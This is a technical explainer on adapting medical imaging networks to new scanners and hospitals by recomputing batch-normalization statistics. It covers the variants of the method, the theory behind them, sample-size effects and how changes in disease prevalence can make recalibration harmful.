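# Recomputing batch-normalization statistics to adapt medical imaging models to new scanners and hospitals

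## Batch normalization, scanner shift and the recomputing of statistics

Recalibration adapts a trained image-analysis network to a new scanner or hospital without retraining it. It works on networks that contain batch normalization (BN), a type of layer that rescales the network's internal signals using means and variances measured on the training images. These statistics may not fit images from a new site, so recalibration replaces them with statistics measured on the site's own scans and leaves the network's learned parameters unchanged. The new scans need no labels, so no radiologist has to outline a tumour or confirm a diagnosis first. This appeals to hospitals, which have many scans but few labeled ones. Without labels, however, the site won't automatically find out if the results get worse.

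### How equipment changes an image

A medical image depends on the machine as well as the patient. In *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2024) list magnetic field strength in MRI, radiation dose in CT and the settings of ultrasound machines among the causes of variation within a single type of imaging. CT images also vary with reconstruction, the step that computes an image from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. Sharp and smooth reconstruction filters produce images of the same lung with different noise and edges. Most MRI scans have no fixed units of brightness, so the same tissue can have quite different grey levels on two machines.

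In pathology, laboratories cut tissue into thin sections, stain them and digitize the slides. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) lists staining reagents, section thickness, scanner and magnification as sources of variation between centres. In *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* (2026), three institutions each used a different scanner model to digitize slides stained for HER2, a protein that matters in breast cancer treatment. One scanner gave warm-toned images in which the strongest staining saturated. Another gave cold-toned images with a weaker stain signal, and the third gave neutral colours with a noisier background. Pathologists could generally read the images from all three scanners.

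A network may not cope as well, because training fits it to the colours and grey levels of the images it sees. In *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one batch of slides and tested it on a second batch, cut from the same tissue blocks but prepared at another time. The model failed on the second batch, even after the researchers recoloured the images toward a common standard. Since the tissue was the same, differences between patients cannot explain the failure. This is scanner or site shift, a change in how images look that comes from equipment, protocol or preparation rather than disease.

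The effect of scanner shift on accuracy varies widely between models. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) compared images of the same sarcoma slides from three scanners. Classifiers built on four pretrained networks lost accuracy when the training and test scanners differed, while classifiers built on two others kept their accuracy. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* (2026), a model that outlines tumours reached a mean Dice score between 82.9% and 84.6% on each of the five scanners tested. (The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0% for none to 100% for a perfect match.) Adapting a model like that to a new scanner would improve it little and could make it worse.

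Shift also occurs in live screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on British data. The system flagged 10.9% of women for recall on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one, though these were different women, so differences between patients may explain part of the gap. When the team ran the system silently at 12 London sites, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Yet its AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Here the level of the scores had changed but their order had not, so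 the team could respond by changing the threshold for recall. If a shift also scrambles the order, no threshold can correct it, and the correction has to be made inside the network.

### The batch-normalization layer

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a map of responses, known as a channel. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that puts every channel on a common scale. It turns a response $x$ in channel $c$ into

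$$y = \gamma_c\,\frac{x-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel, taken over all positions in a group of images, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale $\gamma_c$ and the shift $\beta_c$, along with the filter weights, to reduce the error on labeled images. The mean and variance are computed by averaging, which requires no labels. The scale and shift are included because normalization alone would limit what a layer can represent. Training can recover the layer's original input, if that works best, by setting $\gamma_c$ to the standard deviation and $\beta_c$ to the mean.

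During training, the network processes images in small groups, or batches, and computes $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ from the current batch. Computing them on the whole training set after every update would take too much computation. The calculation of each update also has to include them. Ioffe and Szegedy give the example of a layer that adds a learned constant to its input and then subtracts the mean. Raising the constant raises the mean by the same amount, so the output doesn't change. If the update calculation leaves out this effect on the mean, it will keep raising the constant indefinitely without changing the error. They saw models diverge in this way in early experiments.

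During prediction, or inference, a patient's result should depend only on that patient's scan and should be the same every time. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore fix the means and variances after training at values that represent the whole training set. With these stored statistics, the layer only multiplies and adds. Most software obtains them by keeping a running average of the batch values during training. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, found that this average can lag well behind the network while the network is still changing quickly, though it is usually good enough by the end of training. They suggest thinking of the statistics as trained by a second procedure that runs alongside the main one and needs no labels. One can therefore rerun the second procedure without the first.

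Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training scans, and a new scanner raises all the channel's responses by 4. The average response rises from 10 to 14. Normalizing it with the stored statistics gives (14 − 10)/2 = 2, which in training meant an unusually strong response, and every later layer treats it as one. If the site recomputes the mean on the new scans, it gets 14, and the average response is normalized to 0 again.

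### Recalibration step by step

The engineer first freezes all learned parameters, including the filter weights and every $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$, then runs unlabeled scans from the new site through the network. At the first BN layer, the software computes each channel's mean and variance over all these scans and normalizes with them. It then repeats this at each later BN layer in order. Because the input to the second BN layer depends on how the first one normalized, statistics measured there while the first layer still used its stored statistics would be wrong. Once every layer has its new values, called the target statistics, the network predicts as usual. The baseline is the source-only model, which is the same network used at the same site with its stored statistics.

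Large sets of scans rarely fit into memory at once. Wu and Johnson send them through in batches, with the network frozen, and combine the batch means $\mu_B$ and variances $\sigma_B^2$ afterwards:

$$\mu = \mathrm{E}[\mu_B], \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathrm{E}[\mu_B^2+\sigma_B^2]-\mathrm{E}[\mu_B]^2$$

where E is the average over batches. The variance formula counts the spread inside the batches and also the spread between their means. Small batches still cause trouble, because each layer normalizes with its own batch's noisy values and the errors build up with depth. Wu and Johnson measured this on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They took a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, which they had trained with normalization over only two images at a time, and recomputed its statistics from the same number of images, 10,000, in different groupings.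 The error was 34.4% with batches of two and 32.0% with batches of 100. Larger batches brought no further gain, and in their other tests 1,000 to 10,000 images in total were enough.

Recomputing the statistics repeats the last step of Ioffe and Szegedy's original method on a different hospital's images. It requires a network with BN layers. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, point out that vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, do not benefit because they use a layer that normalizes within each image.

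### Four versions and where they came from

The method began as AdaBN, short for adaptive batch normalization. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, fed photographs from two collections through one trained network and recorded the BN means and variances of each batch of 64. A linear classifier using only those statistics could identify almost perfectly which collection a batch came from. The researchers guessed that a network's weights store information about the classes, while its BN statistics store information about the image source. If so, one can adapt the network to a new source by replacing the statistics and keeping the weights.

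In AdaBN, the cohort version of recalibration, the site collects a set of scans once, computes the statistics and keeps them. Each later prediction then depends only on the patient's own scan, as before. Li and colleagues found that even one batch of 64 images from the new source beat the source-only model in the two transfers they checked. On a standard test with photographs of office objects, average accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.7%, and three of the six transfers got slightly worse. The gain was much larger when they trained a network to outline clouds in pictures from one satellite and applied it to two others. The mean overlap with the true outlines (a stricter relative of the Dice score) rose from 39.0% to 64.5% on one satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% on the other. The satellite test is the closer analogy to a hospital, since the sensor changes and the task stays the same. The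 second satellite's score was still poor after doubling, and a large gain at a new hospital could likewise leave a model performing poorly.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed the statistics for each batch at prediction time. This per-batch version needs no collection phase, and about 100 images per batch gave most of the benefit, but each result depends on which other images are in the batch. They also tried reusing the statistics from the first batch of 500 for all later batches, which is the cohort version with a small cohort, and lost very little of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore came from matching the new conditions in general, and a site can get it without making one patient's result depend on other patients' images in the same batch.

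A running average lies between these two. Maharana and colleagues describe the update, which nudges the statistics with each new batch $t$:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\mu+\lambda\,\mu_t$$

and likewise for the variance. A small $\lambda$ gives a long memory and a large one a short memory. Such a network can follow slow drift in the equipment, but a patient's result then depends on who came earlier, and in what order.

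The fourth version uses a single scan. One image gives a noisy estimate, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the stored statistics (subscript $s$) with those measured on $n$ new images (subscript $t$):

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

The variance follows the same rule. $N$ acts as a pretend number of training images: with $N=16$ and one new image, the stored value keeps 16/17 of the weight. The blend works with larger groups too, and setting $N=0$ drops the stored statistics altogether. (Instance normalization, a different design, takes its statistics from each single image during training as well.)

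Schneider and colleagues open with the hospital case, in which X-rays or tissue slides differ from the training data because they come from another acquisition system, and the difference is consistent across patients. Their experiments, though, used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression to ImageNet's test photographs. On the full set of corrupted images, recalibration raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 50.7%. They also report an error index on which an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. The ResNet-50's index fell from 76.7 to 71.4 with a single image and $N=16$, and to 62.2 with the full set. Without the blend, recalibration needed about eight images to do better than the source-only model.

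### Early signs of harm

These benchmarks can overstate how well the method will work at a new hospital. ImageNet-C contains the same photographs as the clean test set, so the mix of classes doesn't change, but a new hospital may also have a different share of sick patients (prevalence shift).

Recomputing statistics can increase error even on photographs. Wu and Johnson recomputed a network's statistics on images with altered contrast, which lowered its error on such images from 40.8% to 33.1% but raised its error on ordinary images from 23.4% to 39.7%. Statistics from the wrong source can thus raise error by more than the right ones reduce it, which matters in a hospital where scans from several machines arrive in one stream. Recomputing on the ordinary test images themselves, which needed no correction, also raised error slightly, from 23.4% to 23.8%.

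Nado and colleagues saw a bigger loss on ImageNet-v2, a new set of photographs chosen to resemble the original test set, where accuracy dropped from 62.0% to 58.3%. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, improved from 0.085 to 0.065, so a site that checked only calibration would have approved the change. Pretraining also matters. Schneider and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics of a large network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images raised its error index slightly, from 45.7 to 47.3.

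### How Tent differs

Many later studies compare recalibration with Tent, or fold it into Tent, and the two are easy to confuse. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also discard the stored statistics and measure new ones on each batch. Then they go a step further and change the learned scale and shift. The signal for this is the entropy of the predictions,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

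where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. Entropy is high when the network spreads its bets and zero when it puts everything on one class. After each batch Tent adjusts every $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ in the direction that lowers the entropy, so that the next batch meets a network that is a little more confident. This is entropy minimization. It touches less than 1% of the network's parameters, but the changes carry over from batch to batch. Recalibration has no such objective. It never pushes a prediction toward confidence, and a site can undo it by putting the stored statistics back.

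Wang and colleagues ran both methods on heavily corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The source-only model had an error of 40.8%. New statistics alone reduced it to 17.3% and Tent reduced it to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from the statistics. On a harder transfer, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Making the network more confident in its predictions helps when most of them are already right, which was not the case for the house numbers.

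## Theory: which scanner differences are corrected, and how many patients that takes

Recalibration helped in some of the early tests and hurt in others. Much of this pattern depends on which differences a channel's mean and variance can reflect, and on how many independent scans are used to compute them.

### Changes of scale and offset

Suppose a new scanner turns every response $x$ in a channel into $ax+b$. The scale $a$ is positive, and both numbers are the same for all scans and at all positions within a scan. If the patients resemble the training patients, the channel's mean changes from $\mu$ to $a\mu+b$ and its standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $a\sigma$. Normalizing with these target statistics gives

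$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The scale and offset cancel, so the later layers receive almost exactly the values they would have received from the original scanner. The small constant $\epsilon$ in the BN formula causes the slight difference. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) identify this as the best case for AdaBN, the cohort version of recalibration.

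Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a lesion gives a response of 14, which normalizes to (14 − 10)/2 = 2. If a new scanner multiplies all responses by 1.5 and adds 4, the lesion's response becomes 25, and the stored statistics normalize it to (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5. The channel's mean on the new scanner is 19 and its standard deviation is 3, so the target statistics normalize the lesion to (25 − 19)/3 = 2, as in training. The response of average tissue rises from 10 to 19. The stored statistics normalize it to 4.5, more than twice the lesion's value in training, while the target statistics return it to 0.

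The cancellation requires comparable patients, because a change in the patient mix also shifts the mean. It also requires $a$ to be positive. If a new MRI protocol makes bright tissue dark, $a$ is negative but the standard deviation is still positive, so the normalized values have the wrong sign.

### From the image to the deeper layers

The algebra applies to a channel inside the network, but a scanner changes the image. BN usually comes after a convolution, which computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. CT and MRI networks often take a single grey-level image as input. If the scanner multiplies every grey level by $a$ and adds $b$, each weighted sum is multiplied by $a$ and shifted by a constant, and the first BN layer removes both changes. Small errors remain at the edges of the image because software commonly pads the image with zeros, which the scanner doesn't affect.

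Colour slides are harder to correct because a scanner can change each colour by a different factor. For example, a filter that subtracts green from red gives 0 for a spot with both colours at 2 and for a spot with both at 4. If a new scanner multiplies red by 1.5, the responses become 1 and 2. Rescaling and shifting that channel cannot make them equal again without erasing it. Standardizing each colour before the image enters the network would fix this, but not if the scanner's red sensor also picks up some green light.

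Channels deeper in the network can mix in the same way. Suppose two uncorrelated channels each have a standard deviation of 1, and on the new scanner half of the second channel's response leaks into the first. The first channel's variance rises to 1.25. Recalibration brings it back to 1, but the two channels still have a correlation of about 0.45. Recalibration doesn't remove this correlation because it uses only each channel's own mean and variance.

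Even a simple brightness change can become harder to correct if an early layer doesn't remove it. Most convolutional networks follow BN with a step that sets negative values to zero. In the lesion example, the stored statistics turn a training value of $z$ into $1.5z+4.5$. Values of −2 and −1, which both became zero in training, now become 1.5 and 3. The next layer therefore receives differences between tissues that it never received in training, and a new mean and variance there can't remove them. This is another reason to recalibrate the layers in order, starting with the first. If the first layer removes only part of the scanner's effect, the next convolution mixes what remains across channels.

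The layers whose statistics change most may vary with the network and the type of shift. *MS-Net* (2020) compared the stored statistics of prostate MRI networks from different hospitals and found visible differences, especially in the middle layers. Because each hospital's network was trained separately, some of the differences may come from training rather than the scanners. Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by running one network on many kinds of corrupted photographs, and found the largest differences in early and late layers that shrink the feature maps.

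### Blur, borders and new anatomy

A loss of resolution weakens the response to thin edges more than to broad ones, so no single scale corrects both. Burns and Steinhardt point out that normalizing the variance can still amplify the remaining signal. But it also amplifies noise, and it can't restore detail the scanner never recorded. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. At medium severity, recalibration raised accuracy from 27.6% to 45.5% on images with Gaussian noise and from 46.2% to 64.4% on pixelated ones, but lowered it from 38.0% to 37.2% on images with defocus blur. Recalibration can therefore sometimes partly correct changes in fine texture, but a hospital shouldn't expect it to make up for a scanner with poorer resolution.

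Differences between parts of an image also break the assumption of a shared scale and offset. Suppose that training scans were cropped closely around the body, while a new site's scans are half black background, where the channel's response is 0. The channel's mean falls from 10 to 5 and its standard deviation rises from 2 to about 5.2. Recalibration now gives average tissue a value of 0.96 and a lesion 1.73, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.77. The stored statistics would have given the right answer, because the tissue itself looks the same as before. Burns and Steinhardt produced this failure by blacking out all but the central quarter of each photograph's area. Recalibration reduced accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet. A site can prevent much of this by cropping its scans the same way as the training scans.

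Burns and Steinhardt also traced some of the harm on ordinary photographs to a difference in image preparation. Training software often crops and pads images at random to add variety, which affects the stored statistics, but test images don't go through this step. Recalibration treats this harmless difference as a shift and corrects for it. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, recalibration lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8%. Accuracy returned to 94.8% when they applied the random cropping while measuring the target statistics but not while making predictions. On ImageNet-v2, where Nado and colleagues had also seen a loss, the same step raised the recalibrated model's accuracy from 60.9% to 63.8%, slightly above the source-only model's 63.2%. On ImageNet-C, however, it lowered the recalibrated model's accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3%.

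New anatomy may require features that the network never learned. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses the term measurement shift for changes that can be resolved by restoring the features a network extracted before, such as those caused by new scanners or staining techniques. But a network trained on adult knees may have no feature to restore for the growth plates in a child's knee, and rescaling its existing channels won't create one. Schneider and colleagues found something similar with ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs on which standard networks do no better than chance. The error stayed above 99% after recalibration.

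### Matching all the quantiles

Scanners can also change contrast nonlinearly, for example by stretching bright values more than dark ones. Suppose the new scanner turns $x$ into $x^2/10$, and the training responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The new mean is 10.4 and the standard deviation is about 4.0. After recalibration, a lesion with a normalized value of 2 in training gets 2.3, while dark tissue with a normalized value of −2 gets −1.7. Recalibration restores the mean and the spread but leaves the distribution lopsided.

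Adaptive quantile recalibration, the method of Mehrbod and colleagues, matches the whole distribution. Before deployment, the developer runs 10,000 training images through the network and stores 101 percentiles of each channel, from the minimum (the 0th) to the maximum (the 100th). At the new site, the software computes the same percentiles on a batch of unlabeled images. A response $x$ that lies between the new percentiles $p^T_j$ and $p^T_{j+1}$ then moves to the corresponding place between the stored ones:

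$$x \;\mapsto\; p^S_j+\frac{x-p^T_j}{p^T_{j+1}-p^T_j}\,\bigl(p^S_{j+1}-p^S_j\bigr)$$

In the example, the lesion's response was higher than about 97.7% of training responses. Squaring preserves the order of positive values, so the response keeps that rank. The method looks up the training response at the same rank and recovers 14. The same reasoning applies to any change that keeps a channel's responses in order. Mehrbod and colleagues prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer. They also show that matching only the mean and variance leaves a permanent error unless the change is a scale and offset.

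Quantile matching, which matches all the percentiles, was only slightly more accurate than recomputing the mean and variance. On ImageNet-C at medium severity, in batches of 128, the source-only ResNet-50 classified 41.6% of images correctly. Recomputing the mean and variance raised this to 52.7%, and quantile matching raised it to 53.9%. Most of the correctable change in these photographs was apparently in scale and offset. On defocus blur, quantile matching was less accurate than ordinary recalibration (35.1% against 37.2%), but it also works on networks without BN, including vision transformers.

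Quantile matching also needs more data, because small batches give poor estimates of extreme values. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of small, corrupted photographs in 100 classes, it was about one percentage point less accurate than ordinary recalibration with batches of 128 and about equal with batches of 512. Mehrbod and colleagues reduced the problem by estimating the stored minimum and maximum from many small samples of training data. Their error bound also becomes looser where values are rare. Extreme values may matter more in medical images than in photographs, because a small bright lesion can occupy that part of the distribution.

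Eastwood and colleagues likewise store more than two numbers per channel, because they found that many features had skewed or two-peaked distributions. They save a histogram of each feature at the end of the network, then retrain the network's weights on unlabeled target images until the new histograms match. They start with the early layers, reasoning that a change in brightness or blur should need correction only there. Changing the weights allows corrections that recalibration can't make, but it requires training at the hospital.

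### Sampling error and the number of patients

So far the target statistics have been treated as known, but a site has to estimate them from a limited number of scans. Pixels in the same image resemble one another, so it is safer to count images than pixels. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a channel's average response from one image to another. The target mean is the average of $n$ such values. If the images are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the estimated mean is

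$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,(n\,s^2)=\frac{s^2}{n}$$

The typical error is therefore $s/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it takes four times as many images.

The measurements of Schneider and colleagues fit this well. They recalibrated on ImageNet-C with different numbers of images, giving almost no weight to the stored statistics. Their error index was 71.6 with 8 images, 66.8 with 16, 64.5 with 32 and 63.3 with 64, compared with 62.2 with the full set. The excess over the full-set value is 9.4, 4.6, 2.3 and 1.1, so it roughly halves each time the number of images doubles, as $s^2/n$ does.

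Those photographs were independent of one another, but slices from the same patient are not. Let $r$ be the correlation between the channel averages of two slices from one patient, and suppose each patient contributes $m$ slices. The sum over one patient's slices has variance $ms^2+m(m-1)rs^2$, where the second term comes from the correlated pairs. Averaging over all $n$ slices from all patients gives

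$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr), \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent images that would give the same error. With a correlation of 0.8 it works out as follows:

| Patients | Slices per patient | Total slices | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 9.4 |
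| 32 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 32 | 100 | 3,200 | 39.9 |

A patient's slices together count as at most $1/r$ independent images, or 1.25 here, so going from one slice to 100 per patient adds little. Matching 32 independent images therefore takes at least 26 patients. In the lesion example, if $s$ is 1, the typical error in the target mean is 0.9 with 32 slices from one patient and 0.18 with one slice from each of 32 patients. Dividing by the standard deviation of 3 gives errors of 0.3 and 0.06, on a scale where lesions and average tissue are 2 apart.

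Medical statisticians call the divisor $1+(m-1)r$ the design effect and use it when measurements come in clusters. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies it to a trial of electrode placement in which each patient receives about ten electrodes. Even a correlation of 0.2 gives a divisor of 2.8 and raises the required number of electrodes per group from 32 to 90. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which the members of a cluster are identical and measuring more than one of them adds no information. The correlation of 0.8 used here is an illustration. The actual correlation will differ between channels, and a site can estimate it from its own scans as the share of the variance that lies between patients.

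The variance estimate also has sampling error. Schneider and colleagues note that for $n$ independent values from a normal distribution, the estimate is on average $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance. Small samples therefore tend to understate the spread, which makes the normalized values too large in magnitude. Slices from a single patient also don't capture the differences between patients.

Blending in the stored statistics reduces sampling error but brings back some of the old scanner's mean. If the blend counts the stored mean as $N$ images, and $d$ is the true difference between the two scanners' means, the expected squared error is

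$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2 d^2+\left(\frac{n}{N+n}\right)^2\frac{s^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when $N=s^2/d^2$. If the scanner shift is a quarter of the usual variation between images, the best $N$ is 16. If the shift is as large as in the lesion example, the best $N$ is close to zero, so the site should drop the stored mean. *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) sets the balance separately for each BN layer, according to how sensitive the layer is to a change of image source.

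The blend should also weight the new scans by their effective sample size rather than the number of slices. With $N=16$ and 32 slices of one patient, the standard formula gives the new scans two thirds of the weight, while using the effective sample size of 1.2 would give them 7%. The excess weight goes to features of that one patient. *NOTE* (2022) describes a related problem when test images arrive in a correlated sequence, where normalizing with the batch's own statistics can remove useful information. If all the slices come from a patient with unusually dense tissue, for example, recalibration subtracts the density as though the scanner had caused it. The cross-hospital tests address how well segmentation networks perform with statistics from a single image.

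### Batches from two scanners

More patients don't help if their scans come from different machines. Suppose half of a batch comes from the original scanner in the lesion example, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and half from the new one, with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 3. The pooled mean is 14.5. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances, 6.5, plus 20.25 for the distance between the means, which makes the standard deviation about 5.2. Normalizing with these values gives:

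| | Original scanner | New scanner | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tissue | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Lesion | −0.10 | 2.03 | 2 |

A lesion on the original scanner now has a lower value than average tissue on the new one. On the new scanner, the lesion's value happens to be nearly right but average tissue's is not, so the contrast between them is too small. A larger batch would not help, because it would only estimate the same wrong mean more precisely. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that each distribution should ideally have its own statistics.

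Schneider and colleagues checked this by shuffling the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so that each batch contained many kinds at different severities. Recalibration reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with a reduction of 11.5 points when each corruption came separately. Su, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Un-mixing Test-time Adaptation under Heterogeneous Data Streams*, recovered part of the loss by grouping the images into four clusters according to their fine detail, measured with a Fourier transform, and computing BN statistics for each cluster. The error fell from 33.8% to 28.5% on mixed corruptions of CIFAR-10, from 45.8% to 43.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 82.5% to 77.6% on ImageNet. Without the clustering, recalibration on ImageNet had been slightly worse than the source-only model, which had an error of 82.0%.

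A hospital can usually sort its scans more reliably, since the file normally records which machine produced them. Wu and Johnson describe the option of keeping one set of statistics for each source, which requires knowing the source of every image at prediction time. Two protocols on the same machine may also need separate sets if, for example, one uses a sharp reconstruction filter and the other a smooth one. Each set needs its own patients, so at a correlation of 0.8, a hospital with four scanners would need about 104 patients, 26 on each machine, to have the equivalent of 32 independent images per scanner.

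## Theory: how disease prevalence and lesion burden enter the statistics

Keeping separate statistics for each scanner stops the scanners from distorting one another's results, but patients at a new site may still differ from the training patients. Disease, like equipment, changes a channel's responses, so the channel's mean and variance depend on the proportion of patients who are ill. Recalibration removes this effect along with the scanner's.

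### Prevalence in the mean and variance

Suppose a channel late in the network gives one response per patient. Healthy patients have an average response of $m$ and diseased patients an average of $m+\Delta$, and within each group the standard deviation is $s$. If a share $\pi$ of the patients have the disease, the channel's mean is

$$\mu=(1-\pi)\,m+\pi\,(m+\Delta)=m+\pi\Delta$$

The variance has two parts. Patients vary around their own group's average with a variance of $s^2$. The group averages also lie away from the overall mean, by $\pi\Delta$ for healthy patients and $(1-\pi)\Delta$ for diseased ones. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the size of each group gives $(1-\pi)\pi^2\Delta^2+\pi(1-\pi)^2\Delta^2$, which simplifies to $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$. The total is

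$$\sigma^2=s^2+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^2$$

The mean rises linearly with prevalence. The variance peaks at a prevalence of 50% and falls to $s^2$ when all patients are healthy or all are diseased.

### New patients on the same scanner

Suppose the raw response averages 0 in healthy patients and 4 in diseased patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and half of the training patients had the disease. The stored mean is then 2. If the network calls a patient diseased when the normalized response is above zero, the threshold on the raw response is also 2. The network then flags 2.3% of healthy patients and detects 97.7% of diseased ones.

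Now a clinic with the same scanner adopts the network, but only 5% of its patients have the disease. The source-only model keeps the same two rates. Recalibration lowers the mean to 0.2. The threshold also moves to 0.2, because it is set at a normalized value of zero, which always corresponds to the mean. As a result, 42% of healthy patients now exceed the threshold. Among 1,000 patients, false alarms rise from about 22 to 400, while detected cases rise from 49 to 50.

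| Prevalence at the new site | Raw threshold after recalibration | Healthy patients flagged | Diseased patients detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 48.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 42.1% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 21.2% | 99.9% |
| 50% (as in training) | 2.0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.1% | 78.8% |
| 100% | 4.0 | none to flag | 50.0% |

Recalibration causes errors in the larger group, producing false alarms where most people are healthy and missed cases where most are ill.

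The threshold also moves in the wrong direction. A positive result needs stronger evidence when the disease is rare, and the threshold that gives the fewest errors at 5% prevalence is 2.74. A threshold of 0.2 would be best only if a missed case were about 25,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove more generally that, for two groups with equal spread and balanced training data, moving the threshold to the new mean always increases the error rate if only the prevalence changes. *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning* (2023) describes software that learns how far to move the statistics toward those of the new data. When the class shares changed, it learned negative rates, which move the statistics away from those of the new data. In the example here, the best rate would be about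 −0.41.

### A sicker population or a brighter scanner

At 5% prevalence the channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.33. A new scanner could produce the same mean and standard deviation with no change in the patients if it multiplied every response by 0.593 and subtracted 0.987. Recalibration makes the same correction in both cases, which is exactly right for a change of scanner but badly wrong for a change in prevalence.

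A histogram of the responses would distinguish these two cases, since the scanner change leaves two equal peaks and the prevalence change leaves one large peak and one small one. But a method that uses the whole distribution can still produce the same error. Quantile matching, for example, would map the new median to the training median and therefore flag half of all patients, including 47% of the healthy ones.

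Sometimes even the histogram can't distinguish disease from a change of scanner. Diseased patients on the original scanner and healthy patients on a scanner that adds 4 can both give responses centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1. More scans of the same kind would not separate the two groups in this channel. Recalibration centres both groups on zero, and the model then flags half of each.

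*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether new scans differ from a reference set only in disease prevalence or also in appearance. The reference set contains 1,000 to 2,000 images (1,000 four-image exams for mammography). The software estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resamples the reference set to match it. It then compares image features extracted from both sets by a second network. If a difference remains, the appearance of the images must have changed too. The test correctly identified a pure prevalence change 85% of the time with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. When prevalence and scanner changed together, it was correct 77% of the time on chest X-rays and 79% on mammograms, with 1,000 images. The prevalence estimate is least reliable in such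 mixed cases, because methods of this kind assume that the disease looks the same as before. The test also cannot distinguish a new scanner from other changes, such as a higher share of women.

When both things change, recalibration replaces one error with another. If the new scanner turns $x$ into $ax+b$, the correct mean to subtract is the one that the training patients would have had on it. The measured mean differs from this by

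$$a\,(\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{train}})\,\Delta$$

Suppose prevalence falls from 50% to 5% and the new scanner adds 1 to every response. The source-only model flags 16% of healthy patients and the recalibrated one flags 42%. If the scanner adds 3 instead, the source-only model flags 84% and the recalibrated one still flags 42%, so recalibration is better, though still poor. Whether to recalibrate depends on how large the scanner's effect is relative to the effect of the change in patients. The target statistics contain only the sum of the two effects, so they can't be used on their own to separate them.

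### Lesion burden

The same formulas apply to a network that outlines lesions. The groups are now healthy and diseased voxels (the small cubes that make up a 3D scan), and the lesion burden $q$ takes the place of prevalence. A typical lesion voxel has the normalized value

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{s^2+q(1-q)\,\Delta^2}}$$

With the same numbers as before, this is 3.7 at a lesion burden of 1% and 1.7 at 20%. The lesion looks the same in both scans, but at 20% it contributes more to both the mean that the network subtracts and the standard deviation that it divides by.

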